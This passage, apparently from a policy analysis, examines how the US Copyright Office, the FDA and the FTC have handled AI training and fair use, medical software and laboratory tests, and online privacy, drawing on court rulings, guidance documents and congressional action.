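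Courts cannot strike down a recommendation, because it binds nobody. New leaders have not resisted this one much, since the idea has support in both parties, but Congress has so far given the Office only part of what it asked for. The recommendation also came late. Tennessee and other states had already begun to write their own replica laws, and cheap voice-cloning tools were in wide use.

### Training data and fair use

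The Office opened its inquiry into AI on August 30, 2023. Its questions included how developers collect and use copyrighted works, how fair use applies, and whether developers could buy licences. The Office summarised the comments it received in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The venture capital firm a16z predicted that copyright liability would "kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models and that the United States would lose its lead. The Copyright Alliance warned that unlicensed training would destroy the market for licences and flood the remaining markets with poor substitutes.

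Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Congress wrote the doctrine into the 1976 Act as four factors for courts to weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. The person who copied has to prove that the use was fair. The Office released its analysis of fair use on May 9, 2025 as a "pre-publication version", saying that members of Congress and others had asked for it. Six weeks later, two federal judges in San Francisco issued the first rulings on generative AI and fair use.

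The analysis of purpose depends on whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different aim from the original. The Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but only to a degree. Using a model to help researchers analyse texts serves a purpose far from that of the books it was trained on, while using one to write rival books serves a much closer purpose. The Office rejected developers' argument that a model learns as a human reader does, because people may not copy whole libraries in order to learn. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the developer of the Claude models. He likened the software to a reader who wants to become a writer and held that the training was fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also found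 training highly transformative.

The Office also considered the source of the copies. It thought a developer's knowing use of pirated works should weigh against fair use but not decide the question. Alsup treated the piracy as a separate act, holding that Anthropic could train on books but had no right to build a permanent library of millions of pirated ones. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) described this as a somewhat nuanced path. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the library.

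The nature of the works and the amount copied caused less disagreement. Novels and paintings are close to the core of copyright, and developers copy them whole, and both facts count against fair use. The Office accepted that training may require whole works, and it looked more favorably on developers whose systems keep users from extracting copies. Both judges found the amount copied reasonable for the purpose.

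Most of the dispute concerns the market. Courts have traditionally asked whether the copy replaces sales of the original. The Office argued that they should also count market dilution, which happens when a system produces so many works of the same kind that human authors sell less, even if no output copies anyone's book. For example, if thousands of AI-written romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the novels that the system learned from. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory".

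Alsup dismissed the dilution theory, saying that authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing works. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because a school does not give one person the means to produce endless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases. But the thirteen authors who sued Meta presented no meaningful evidence of it, and because he found Meta's use highly transformative, they had to win decisively on market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains. Meta won, though other authors could use Chhabria's reasoning against the company.

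The Office also said that lost licence fees should count against fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both disagreed. The Office's argument looks circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. The Office replies that courts have long counted lost fees where a working market already exists, and developers have by now signed many licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026) relies on that market in its brief in a large group of cases against OpenAI, and asks the court not to follow *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

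A third dispute reached an appeals court first. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are Thomson Reuters's short summaries of the legal points in judicial opinions. In February 2025 Thomson Reuters won the first US ruling on fair use and AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS wanted to use Thomson Reuters's work for a very similar purpose and compete directly with it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for protecting headnotes at all, since there may be few ways to restate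 a point of law. ROSS's tool found judicial opinions and did not write new text, so the ruling is a limited guide to cases about chatbots. It fits the Office's view that a use becomes harder to defend as it gets closer to the original's market.

Little evidence suggests that the Office's report influenced the judges. The law firm Manatt, in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, expected it to have some persuasive authority, but neither San Francisco ruling depends on it. Chhabria had also pressed Meta's lawyers on market dilution at a hearing on May 1, eight days before the report came out. The report may have helped litigants more. Publishers were still arguing dilution in the OpenAI cases in October 2026, citing a Microsoft employee's conclusion that AI-generated substitutes had left some authors unable to sell their books (Copyhype,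 2026).

OpenAI's requests for judgment without a trial are before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Copyright Alliance counts more than 100 AI copyright suits. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) concluded on November 5 that the question was still open.

### The attempt to dismiss the Register

On May 8, 2025, the day before the training report appeared, President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress and Perlmutter's superior. He later named Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian. On May 10 the White House personnel office emailed Perlmutter to dismiss her "effective immediately", as Howe reported in *Supreme Court defers decision* (2025). Perlmutter alleges that the President acted because he disagreed with the advice in the report. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. The Office may also have hurried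 the report out because it expected new leadership after Hayden's dismissal.

Perlmutter sued on May 22, arguing that only a lawful Librarian can dismiss the Register and that Blanche was not one. The President had appointed him under a law on temporary vacancies that covers executive agencies, and she said the Library of Congress belongs to the legislative branch. The government answered that the Library is an executive agency for this purpose. In the *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025), the Solicitor General described the Register as an executive officer whom the President can remove. The government argued that the Register's work, issuing regulations and administering copyright law, is executive wherever the Office sits. It also argued that a court could award Perlmutter back pay but could not reinstate her.

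District Judge Timothy Kelly refused to reinstate Perlmutter while her case continued because he found she had not shown irreparable harm. On September 10, 2025, the appeals court in Washington reversed that result 2–1. Judge Florence Pan wrote that the President had tried to remove Congress's own adviser because of her advice, and compared this to firing a federal judge's law clerk, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter*. Judge Justin Walker dissented, noting that the Supreme Court had repeatedly let the President remove officers who exercise executive power while their lawsuits were pending. He thought the Register was such an officer.

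The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. The justices waited until they had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*, then refused on June 30, 2026, in two sentences that left the merits undecided. Perlmutter remains in office. In August she cited *Cook* in a new brief to the appeals court (Robertson, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*, 2026). The administration replied that the decision gave her no right to stay in office. The last briefs were due by October 30.

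*Slaughter* probably weakens Pan's reasoning, since the majority treated making rules and deciding cases as executive work, and the Office does some of both. Perlmutter's argument about the vacancies law is stronger, as Reid argued in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026), because it does not depend on what kind of power she exercises. The Register's independence has always depended on Presidents choosing not to interfere. Reid also pointed out that winning would not make Perlmutter secure, because the Senate could confirm a new Librarian at any time, and that person could lawfully replace her.

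The House responded on June 8, 2026 by passing the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, a bipartisan commission of Congress would choose the Librarian, who would lose authority over the Copyright Office. The President would appoint the Register, subject to Senate confirmation. A Techdirt critic objected that this would make the Office more political. The bill would give Congress more control over the Library and the President more direct control over the Register, who advises Congress on copyright.

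### Advice without legal force

The Office's opinions mattered most where it also had the power to decide. Under the 2023 guidance, an examiner will refuse to register a raw Midjourney picture, and the applicant must accept that or go to court. The Office has similar power over fair use in one narrow area, where it reviews proposed exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks every three years. It has no such role in AI training. Congress left the four fair use factors to the courts, so a judge may ignore the Office's views, and other parts of the government can offer different ones. In September 2026 ROSS drew the Third Circuit's attention to a Justice Department statement about AI, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support fair use, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

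An advisory report still has some advantages. The Office collected evidence from both sides that no single lawsuit would have produced, and it analyzed dilution carefully before most courts had to consider it. It avoided a defeat like the FDA's over tobacco because it claimed no power that a court could take away. But if Perlmutter's account is right, the report's lack of legal force did not protect the Office from political retaliation. Advice of this kind is also slow. The Office took 20 months to produce the training report, and by then developers had trained several generations of models.

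The training analysis therefore does poorly on most of the tests. No court can uphold or strike it down, and the few judges who have ruled have accepted some parts and rejected others. Congress has not acted on it. The report reached the courts just before their first rulings on generative AI, but too late to influence how developers built their systems.

The durability of the Copyright Office's May 2025 text is especially doubtful. When the Office released it, it promised a final version "in the near future", with no substantive changes expected. By early 2026 the Office was promising one only "in the future" on its web page, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, and in late October EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* still referred to the May 2025 text. No final version seems to have appeared. The next Register could publish a different analysis,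 or none, without having to justify the change to a court.

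## The FDA, medical software and laboratory tests

The Copyright Office can only advise on how developers train AI, but the FDA can keep a medical product off the market. Much therefore depends on whether it treats a new product as a medical device. The FDA has faced that question about software since the 1980s, and for even longer about tests that laboratories design for their own use. It published its software policies and revised them often, and Congress adopted several of them. The FDA also claimed for decades that it could regulate the laboratory tests but didn't do so, and when it tried, it lost in court within a year.

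### The 1976 device law

Until 1976 the FDA could act against most dangerous devices only after they were on sale. Injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that doctors placed in the womb, helped persuade Congress to require review before sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year cover any "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body. (An in vitro reagent is a substance for testing samples outside the body.) Because the definition depends partly on the maker's intention, an ordinary camera becomes a device if a company sells it for diagnosing skin cancer.

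The law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, which companies can usually sell without asking the FDA first, as long as they follow general rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most software that analyses scans. Class III covers products such as pacemakers, whose failure can kill a patient.

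For most class II devices, the company files a notification, called a 510(k) after its section of the act, to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. A class III device needs premarket approval, for which the company must show, usually with clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. A new kind of device has no equivalent on the market, so it falls into class III automatically, however harmless it is. In 1997 Congress added a route called De Novo for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA puts such a device in class I or II and sets conditions that every later device of the same type must meet.

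All of these procedures work best for products that change little after review. A company must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of an artificial hip may go years without making such a change, but a software company may want to release one every few weeks. Because a review takes months, it would delay these updates, some of which fix faults or close security holes. Software that learns from new data after sale fits these procedures worst, because the program a hospital uses may no longer be the one the FDA reviewed.

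### From a draft policy to the Cures Act

Nobody seriously doubted that the FDA could regulate software inside a machine. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, partly because of programming errors, was plainly a device. Standalone programs were harder to classify. A program that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms is intended for diagnosing disease, but so is a medical textbook, which the FDA does not review.

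In September 1987 the FDA published a draft policy on computer products. Under its main principle, "competent human intervention", the FDA would mostly leave a program alone if a doctor could use their own judgment to check its output before it affected a patient. Officials revised the draft in 1989 but never finished it. They withdrew it in 2005, explaining that medical software had become too varied and complex for it. Developers had relied on the unfinished draft for 18 years, and they had no general policy for the next eight.

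Smartphones made the gap more serious. The FDA proposed guidance on mobile apps in 2011 and issued the final version in September 2013, after receiving more than 130 comments. It classified apps by what they do, regardless of the hardware they run on. Apps that use attached sensors to turn a phone into a heart monitor are devices, as are apps that control the pump on a blood pressure cuff. The FDA said it would exercise enforcement discretion for apps that might meet the definition but posed little risk, such as those that help patients keep track of their own treatment. It also listed apps it did not consider devices, including electronic textbooks. The FDA has since revised the guidance several times.

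The 2013 guidance left out clinical decision support, software that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment. Congress addressed it in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 13, 2016, which removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. Four were fairly easy: administrative software such as billing, general wellness apps, electronic patient records, and programs that store or display results. The FDA had already stopped enforcing its requirements for much of this software. In 2011, for example, it issued a rule that put systems for storing and transferring device data in class I, and in 2015 it announced that it would not enforce the rule's requirements.

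The fifth exclusion covered decision-support software for health professionals, under four conditions that the FDA is still interpreting ten years later. Congress also let the FDA bring excluded software back under the device rules if it finds, after notice and comment, that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

The Cures Act reduced the number of software programs that the FDA had to review but did not change how it reviewed the rest. In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test a process in which officials would assess the company before the product. A company with a proven "culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a shorter review for its software, or perhaps none for low-risk products. In return, it would keep giving the FDA data on how its software performed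 in use.

The FDA chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people the same questions. The FDA described the results in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

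The FDA tested the idea in two ways. Its staff first went back to applications they had already decided and tried to decide them again, with a company appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. They could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a full report, but a summary raised more questions than it answered. Staff then ran mock Pre-Cert reviews alongside real ones, which still determined the outcome.

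The 1976 law limited the mock reviews. The FDA could formally apply the new approach only through De Novo, and few of the nine companies' products qualified for that route. De Novo conditions also apply to every later device of the same type, so conditions written for an appraised company would have applied to competitors that had not been appraised. The FDA could not require the companies to provide any information beyond what the statute already demanded. The companies volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

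In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot, concluding that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers and that Congress would have to create a new route for software alongside the old ones. One expert, who had warned early on that the FDA lacked the legal authority, said he felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

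The pilot had problems beyond the FDA's lack of authority. The FDA admitted that it had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria and that the results were too vague to support a decision. Its staff collected 250 performance measures, such as customer complaints and how often a company had to reverse an update, but could not identify a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. For moderate-risk devices, they still wanted to check each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. Even with a new statute, the FDA would have had to show that a well-run company reliably makes safe software. Congress has not created the new route, and the pilot's findings give it little evidence that the route would work.

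### Approving changes in advance

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. Like other AI devices at the time, it was "locked", meaning the algorithm did not change unless the company changed it. A year later the FDA published a discussion paper on AI that would keep changing. It proposed that a company's first application describe the changes it intended to make and how it would make them safely. If the FDA accepted the plan, the company could make those changes without applying again.

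In February 2020, before it had explicit statutory authority to do so, the FDA used De Novo to authorise heart ultrasound software from Caption Health with a plan for future changes attached. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, three months after the FDA gave up on Pre-Cert. The statute calls the document a predetermined change control plan and allows one for both cleared and approved devices. It also limits gradual drift by requiring a competitor that wants to show equivalence to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version made under the plan. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on what companies should put in a plan for AI software.

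Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans and alerts a radiologist. The FDA has cleared it for scanners from two manufacturers, after tests in which it found 90% of bleeds and correctly passed 88% of normal scans. The company's plan for updating the software has three parts. The first lists the planned changes, which are retraining the algorithm on more scans and extending it to a third manufacturer's scanners. The second is a protocol for testing each new version. Test scans must come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and radiologists must label them without seeing the software's answers. The new version must find at least 90% of bleeds on every make of scanner and pass at least 88% of normal scans. The third part assesses the risks, such as a version that improves on average but does worse for older patients, and explains how the tests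 would catch them.

A year later the company retrains the algorithm and tests both versions on 500 new scans, 200 of them showing bleeds, from the two original makes of scanner. The old version finds 180 of the bleeds (90%) and passes 264 of the 300 normal scans (88%). The new version finds 188 bleeds (94%) and passes 267 normal scans (89%), and it meets the threshold on each make. The company records the results, updates the label and releases the new version without another application. On the third make of scanner, the new version finds only 70 of 80 bleeds (87.5%), so the company may not turn it on there. The company would need a new application to add clot detection, however well the software performed, because the plan covers only bleeds.

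The FDA therefore still reviews the product before sale, but it also reviews the company's plan for changing it. It has to trust the company to run the tests properly, although inspectors can check the records later. Such plans suit changes that a company can foresee and test before release. They would be much harder to write for software that kept learning separately at each hospital, since every hospital would soon have its own version to test.

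### The January 2026 guidance on decision support

The FDA took almost six years to finish its guidance on the Cures Act's exclusion for decision-support software. It published drafts in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022, then replaced that version on January 6, 2026, and again on January 29. The current version is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

A program, such as one that recommends treatments for an irregular heartbeat, must meet all four of the statute's criteria to fall outside the definition of a device. First, it may not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a continuous heart trace, so a program that reads the trace itself is a device. Second, it must work with medical information, such as a cardiologist's written report of the trace, the patient's other results or published treatment guidelines. Third,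 it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, so a version for patients would not qualify. Fourth, the professional must be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently, and not rely primarily on the software.

This last criterion is close to the "competent human intervention" of 1987. The FDA reads the criterion to exclude software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency also recommends that the developer explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on, and how well it did in clinical studies. This is hard to do for software that uses a complex AI model, because the developers themselves may not be able to explain a particular answer.

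Most of the dispute has concerned the third criterion. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read "recommendations" to mean a list of options, and it treated programs that gave a single answer or calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease as devices. An industry coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance, and the FDA refused in January 2025. A year later it relaxed some of the positions it had defended in that refusal (National Law Review, 2026).

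The FDA still reads the statute to mean that a program fails the third criterion if it gives one specific answer. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the program meets the other criteria, the FDA will use enforcement discretion and not enforce the device requirements. The FDA's examples draw fine distinctions. It will not enforce the requirements against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Software may also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis without facing the requirements, as long as it does not analyze the scan itself.

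Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, pointed out that the FDA issued the January 6 version without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA regulations require the agency to publish a draft and take comments before it makes more than minor changes to its interpretation of a statute, unless it considers consultation infeasible or inappropriate. Comments might have exposed some of the gaps. The FDA did not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate", a problem that lawyers at Covington raised in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). It also gave no cut-off between 24 hours and the longer periods it will tolerate.

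FDA Commissioner Martin Makary said in a video that the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger agreed that the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but worried that some of the risk scores doctors will now see may lack proper validation. They also did not understand why the FDA chose enforcement discretion over a broader reading of the criterion. Both approaches give developers the same freedom, but the FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion more easily.

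On the same day in January 2026, the FDA reversed its position on wearable devices. In 2025 it had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, arguing that any estimate of blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. Under the new guidance, a band may estimate blood pressure or blood glucose for wellness purposes if the company makes no medical claims and the band's sensors don't pierce the skin.

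### Authorised AI devices and the evidence for them

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 in the September 2026 update, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the entries, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that measuring features in images was still the most common use, though its share had recently declined.

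The evidence behind these devices is often thin. A study in JAMA Health Forum examined the FDA's summaries for 691 of them. Only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial, and fewer than 1% reported what happened to patients, according to IntuitionLabs. Companies had recalled 5.8% of the devices. The summaries may omit some evidence, and a program that measures a tumour may not need a randomised trial. But when a program changes treatment, its accuracy on stored scans does not show that patients do better.

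The statute largely explains the lack of trials. Of the 1,247 devices on the list in July 2025, 1,195 had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. A company on that route has to show that its product is equivalent to an earlier one, which it can often do by testing the software on existing images. The earlier product may also be an AI product that reached the market in the same way.

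No device on the list uses generative AI, but patients and doctors can still use it for medical questions. The FDA's power depends on a product's intended use, so a chatbot that its developer sells for general purposes can answer such questions without FDA review. In August 2026 the FDA began an inquiry into generative AI devices with a discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA proposed to judge risk by how strongly a tool directs its user or acts by itself, and by the consequences of a wrong answer. The FDA (2026) also asked about foundation models, which developers adapt to many uses, and about systems that act autonomously. The comment period closed on October 19.

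### Laboratory-developed tests

A hospital can buy a diagnostic test as a kit, or its laboratory can design and run its own, called a laboratory-developed test. Most newborn screening and much genetic testing for cancer depend on laboratory-developed tests. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Tina Papagiannopoulos wrote that their regulation has been one of the most contested issues in food and drug law for decades.

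The FDA regulated test kits as devices and maintained that in-house tests were devices too, but it chose not to enforce device requirements for in-house tests. Laboratories answered to the Medicare agency under a separate statute, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which Congress greatly expanded in 1988. CLIA inspectors check staff qualifications, quality controls and whether a laboratory measures things accurately. If a laboratory claims that a protein in the blood predicts cancer, CLIA inspectors check whether it measures the protein correctly, while an FDA reviewer would also want evidence that the protein predicts cancer.

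This arrangement made sense while most in-house tests were simple and served a hospital's own patients, but it became harder to defend as commercial laboratories began selling complex tests nationwide. The blood-testing company Theranos, whose results proved unreliable, ran most of its tests in its own laboratories. In 2014 the FDA proposed guidance that would have phased in oversight, but it dropped the proposal after the 2016 election. In 2020 the first Trump administration announced that the FDA could not require review of these tests without a formal rule, and in 2021 the Biden administration withdrew that policy.

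Congress nearly settled the matter in 2022, when senators included the VALID Act in a bill renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA. The act would have created a single system for kits and in-house tests, but Congress left it out of the version it enacted. The FDA then turned to a legislative rule. On May 6, 2024, it added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. It planned to phase in the requirements over about four years and to continue not requiring review of most tests already on the market.

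Laboratory groups and physicians sued in Texas. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan vacated the rule, cancelling it for everyone. He reasoned that every item in the statutory definition of a device, from "instrument" to "in vitro reagent", is a physical object, so the catch-all phrase "similar or related article" must also refer to physical objects. In his view, a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform on a sample when a doctor orders it. The FDA had argued that a test is a system of instruments and reagents, which are physical objects. That argument had some force, since the same components would have been a device if the laboratory had packaged and sold them. But Jordan found that Congress had written the device law for manufactured goods and CLIA for laboratories.

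The FDA, by then under the second Trump administration, did not appeal. On September 19, 2025, it removed the ten words without taking comments, because the court had already cancelled the rule. In its notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), it estimated that losing the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year but forgo about $3.7 billion a year in benefits. These figures reverse the FDA's 2024 estimates of the rule's costs and benefits, and are uncertain enough that the savings could exceed the lost benefits. In *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine that had opposed the rule, argued that the rule would have burdened laboratories, stifled innovation and compromised patient care.

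CLIA now provides the only federal oversight of most of these tests, and that oversight may become weaker. The Medicare agency asked for comments on its laboratory rules by September 14, 2026. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, Sundling (2026) warned that a deregulatory proposal was likely to follow. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the groups that sued the FDA, told the agency that laboratories should meet or exceed the CLIA standards.

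### How inaction weakened the FDA's claim

Jordan decided the case mainly on the text of the statute, but the FDA's long inaction also weakened its position. The FDA argued that it already had power over laboratory tests when Congress rewrote CLIA in 1988 and was choosing not to use it. Jordan found no sign that Congress knew this. The legislative history discussed at length how CLIA would overlap with Medicare and state rules, but mentions of the FDA were "conspicuously absent", as the Congressional Research Service recounted. If the FDA had been reviewing laboratory tests in 1988, Congress would probably have had to confirm that power or remove it. Because it wasn't, Congress could build a system of laboratory regulation without mentioning the FDA.

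Because it did not act, the FDA also lacked the early and consistent interpretation that carries weight under *Loper Bright*. It did not clearly assert its power over in-house tests until the 1990s, and its policy then changed with the administration. Laboratories built a large industry on the assumption that the FDA would not interfere. By 2024, a rule that might have seemed routine in 1976 looked like a takeover of the field. The FDA had claimed power over these tests without using it, and this helped it very little, even though in the tobacco case it had denied for decades that it had the power.

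The FDA might have lost anyway, since years of enforcement cannot make a service a device under the law. But courts would have decided an earlier case under *Chevron* deference, and the FDA would have faced a much smaller industry. If the FDA had still lost, Congress would have had decades to change the law.

Jordan's reasoning could also have threatened the FDA's power over software, which is not obviously a physical object. But when Congress excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device in the 2016 Cures Act, it implied that other software could be one. The exclusion reduced the FDA's authority over software while strengthening its legal claim to regulate the rest.

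The new enforcement discretion for single recommendations has some of the weaknesses of the laboratory policy. The FDA insists that the software is a device but declines to regulate it. If a later commissioner changes course, developers can argue that a single recommendation counts as a recommendation under the statute, which therefore excluded their products all along. The FDA is in a better position than it was with laboratory tests, because it has published the policy with examples and actively regulates similar software. But the longer it waits to regulate this software, the harder it will be to start.

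### Software and laboratory tests on the four tests

The software policies remain largely untested in court. Opponents of the 2022 guidance complained to the FDA instead of suing, and the January 2026 version gives developers little reason to sue. The only court that considered the laboratory rule struck it down.

The FDA's approach to mobile apps has survived three changes of President, probably because it mostly left low-risk products alone and few people objected. The agency's 2022 interpretation of the Cures Act lasted just over three years. Change control plans are more secure because they are authorized by a statute, which a new commissioner cannot withdraw, though the FDA could still approve few of them. The FDA's non-enforcement policy on laboratory tests lasted 48 years. The rule that replaced it lasted less than 11 months, and the new administration did not defend it on appeal.

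The FDA had the most success in Congress when it had already shown that an idea worked on a small scale. Congress wrote much of the agency's enforcement discretion into law in the Cures Act, and it did the same in the 2022 statute for change control plans, which the FDA had already tried with a real product. For Pre-Cert and laboratory tests, the FDA needed Congress to create a new system, and neither proposal passed.

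The FDA's timing has been uneven. It issued guidance on mobile apps about five years after the first app stores opened, early enough to shape the market. Change control plans were available before most AI developers needed them. The FDA issued guidance on decision support almost six years after the statute, then changed it as AI tools were spreading through hospitals. It acted on laboratory tests 48 years after the device law and 36 years after Congress created a separate regulatory system for laboratories.

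## The FTC and online privacy, 1995 to 2022

Section 5 of the FTC's founding act has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. When websites began collecting personal information in the mid-1990s, no general law limited what they could do with it, so the FTC had to work out how much of the problem Section 5 covered. It tried persuasion first, then asked Congress for a statute, and ended up making privacy policy mainly through settlements with individual companies.

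### What Section 5 forbids

The FTC defined "deceptive" and "unfair" in policy statements in the early 1980s. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994.

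If a shopping site promises never to share its customers' addresses and then sells the addresses to advertisers, it has deceived its customers, and the FTC doesn't have to show that anybody lost money. If the site had promised nothing, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, which is much harder when the only result is more junk mail. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

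The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks a rule or an existing order, so a privacy rule would have been valuable. But Congress has made it hard for the FTC to write one.

### The children's advertising fight

The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed that the FTC could issue rules defining unfair and deceptive practices, but required hearings at which opponents could cross-examine witnesses. In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. It also proposed to ban advertising the most sugary foods to somewhat older children. The Washington Post's editors wrote that this would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) revived the phrase to attack the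 FTC's proposed policy on AI chatbots.

Broadcasters, food companies and advertisers lobbied Congress, which let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980. The FTC Improvements Act of that year barred the agency from using unfairness to justify a rule on children's advertising. It also lengthened the procedure for other rules. The FTC abandoned its proposal on children's advertising in 1981.

*FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*, a guide by the privacy campaign group EPIC, sets out the current procedure for making such a rule. The FTC must publish an advance notice asking for comments, then give Congress 30 days' warning before it proposes any text. When it proposes the text, it must also publish a preliminary analysis of the rule's effects and find that the practices the rule targets are "prevalent". If anyone asks for a hearing, the FTC must hold one and allow cross-examination.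 The presiding officer makes a recommendation, and only then can the commissioners vote on a final rule, which needs its own analysis. Most agencies have to do much less. The FTC started very few new rules under this procedure in the forty years after it was adopted.

### Self-regulation and the 1998 survey

The FTC began studying online privacy in 1995 and held workshops with companies and consumer groups over the next two years. It hoped companies would voluntarily adopt four principles: telling people what information they collected (notice), letting them decide how it was used (choice), letting them see and correct it (access), and protecting it (security).

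In March 1998, forty FTC staff members spent two weeks checking more than 1,400 websites, divided into six samples. In the general sample of 674 commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of the 111 most popular sites, 71% gave some notice. The 212 children's sites alarmed the commissioners most. Nearly nine in ten collected personal information from children, and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it.

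All five commissioners approved the resulting report in June 1998. It recommended a law on children's privacy but none yet for adults. Four months later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Congress also let the FTC write the detailed rules through ordinary notice and comment and seek civil penalties from violators. The FTC finished its rule a year later, far faster than it could have under Magnuson-Moss.

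The FTC gave self-regulation another year to protect adults' privacy. In 1999 Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown, found that 65.7% of sites posted some information about their privacy practices. The FTC compared this with its own earlier figure of 14%, but the comparison made the industry's progress look greater than it was, because Culnan had sampled the busier sites, which together received nearly all consumer traffic. Of the very busiest sites, 71% had already posted some information in 1998. In Culnan's draft results, only 12% of the sites that collected personal information addressed all four principles. In *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), the FTC nevertheless advised Congress to wait.

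### The request to Congress in 2000

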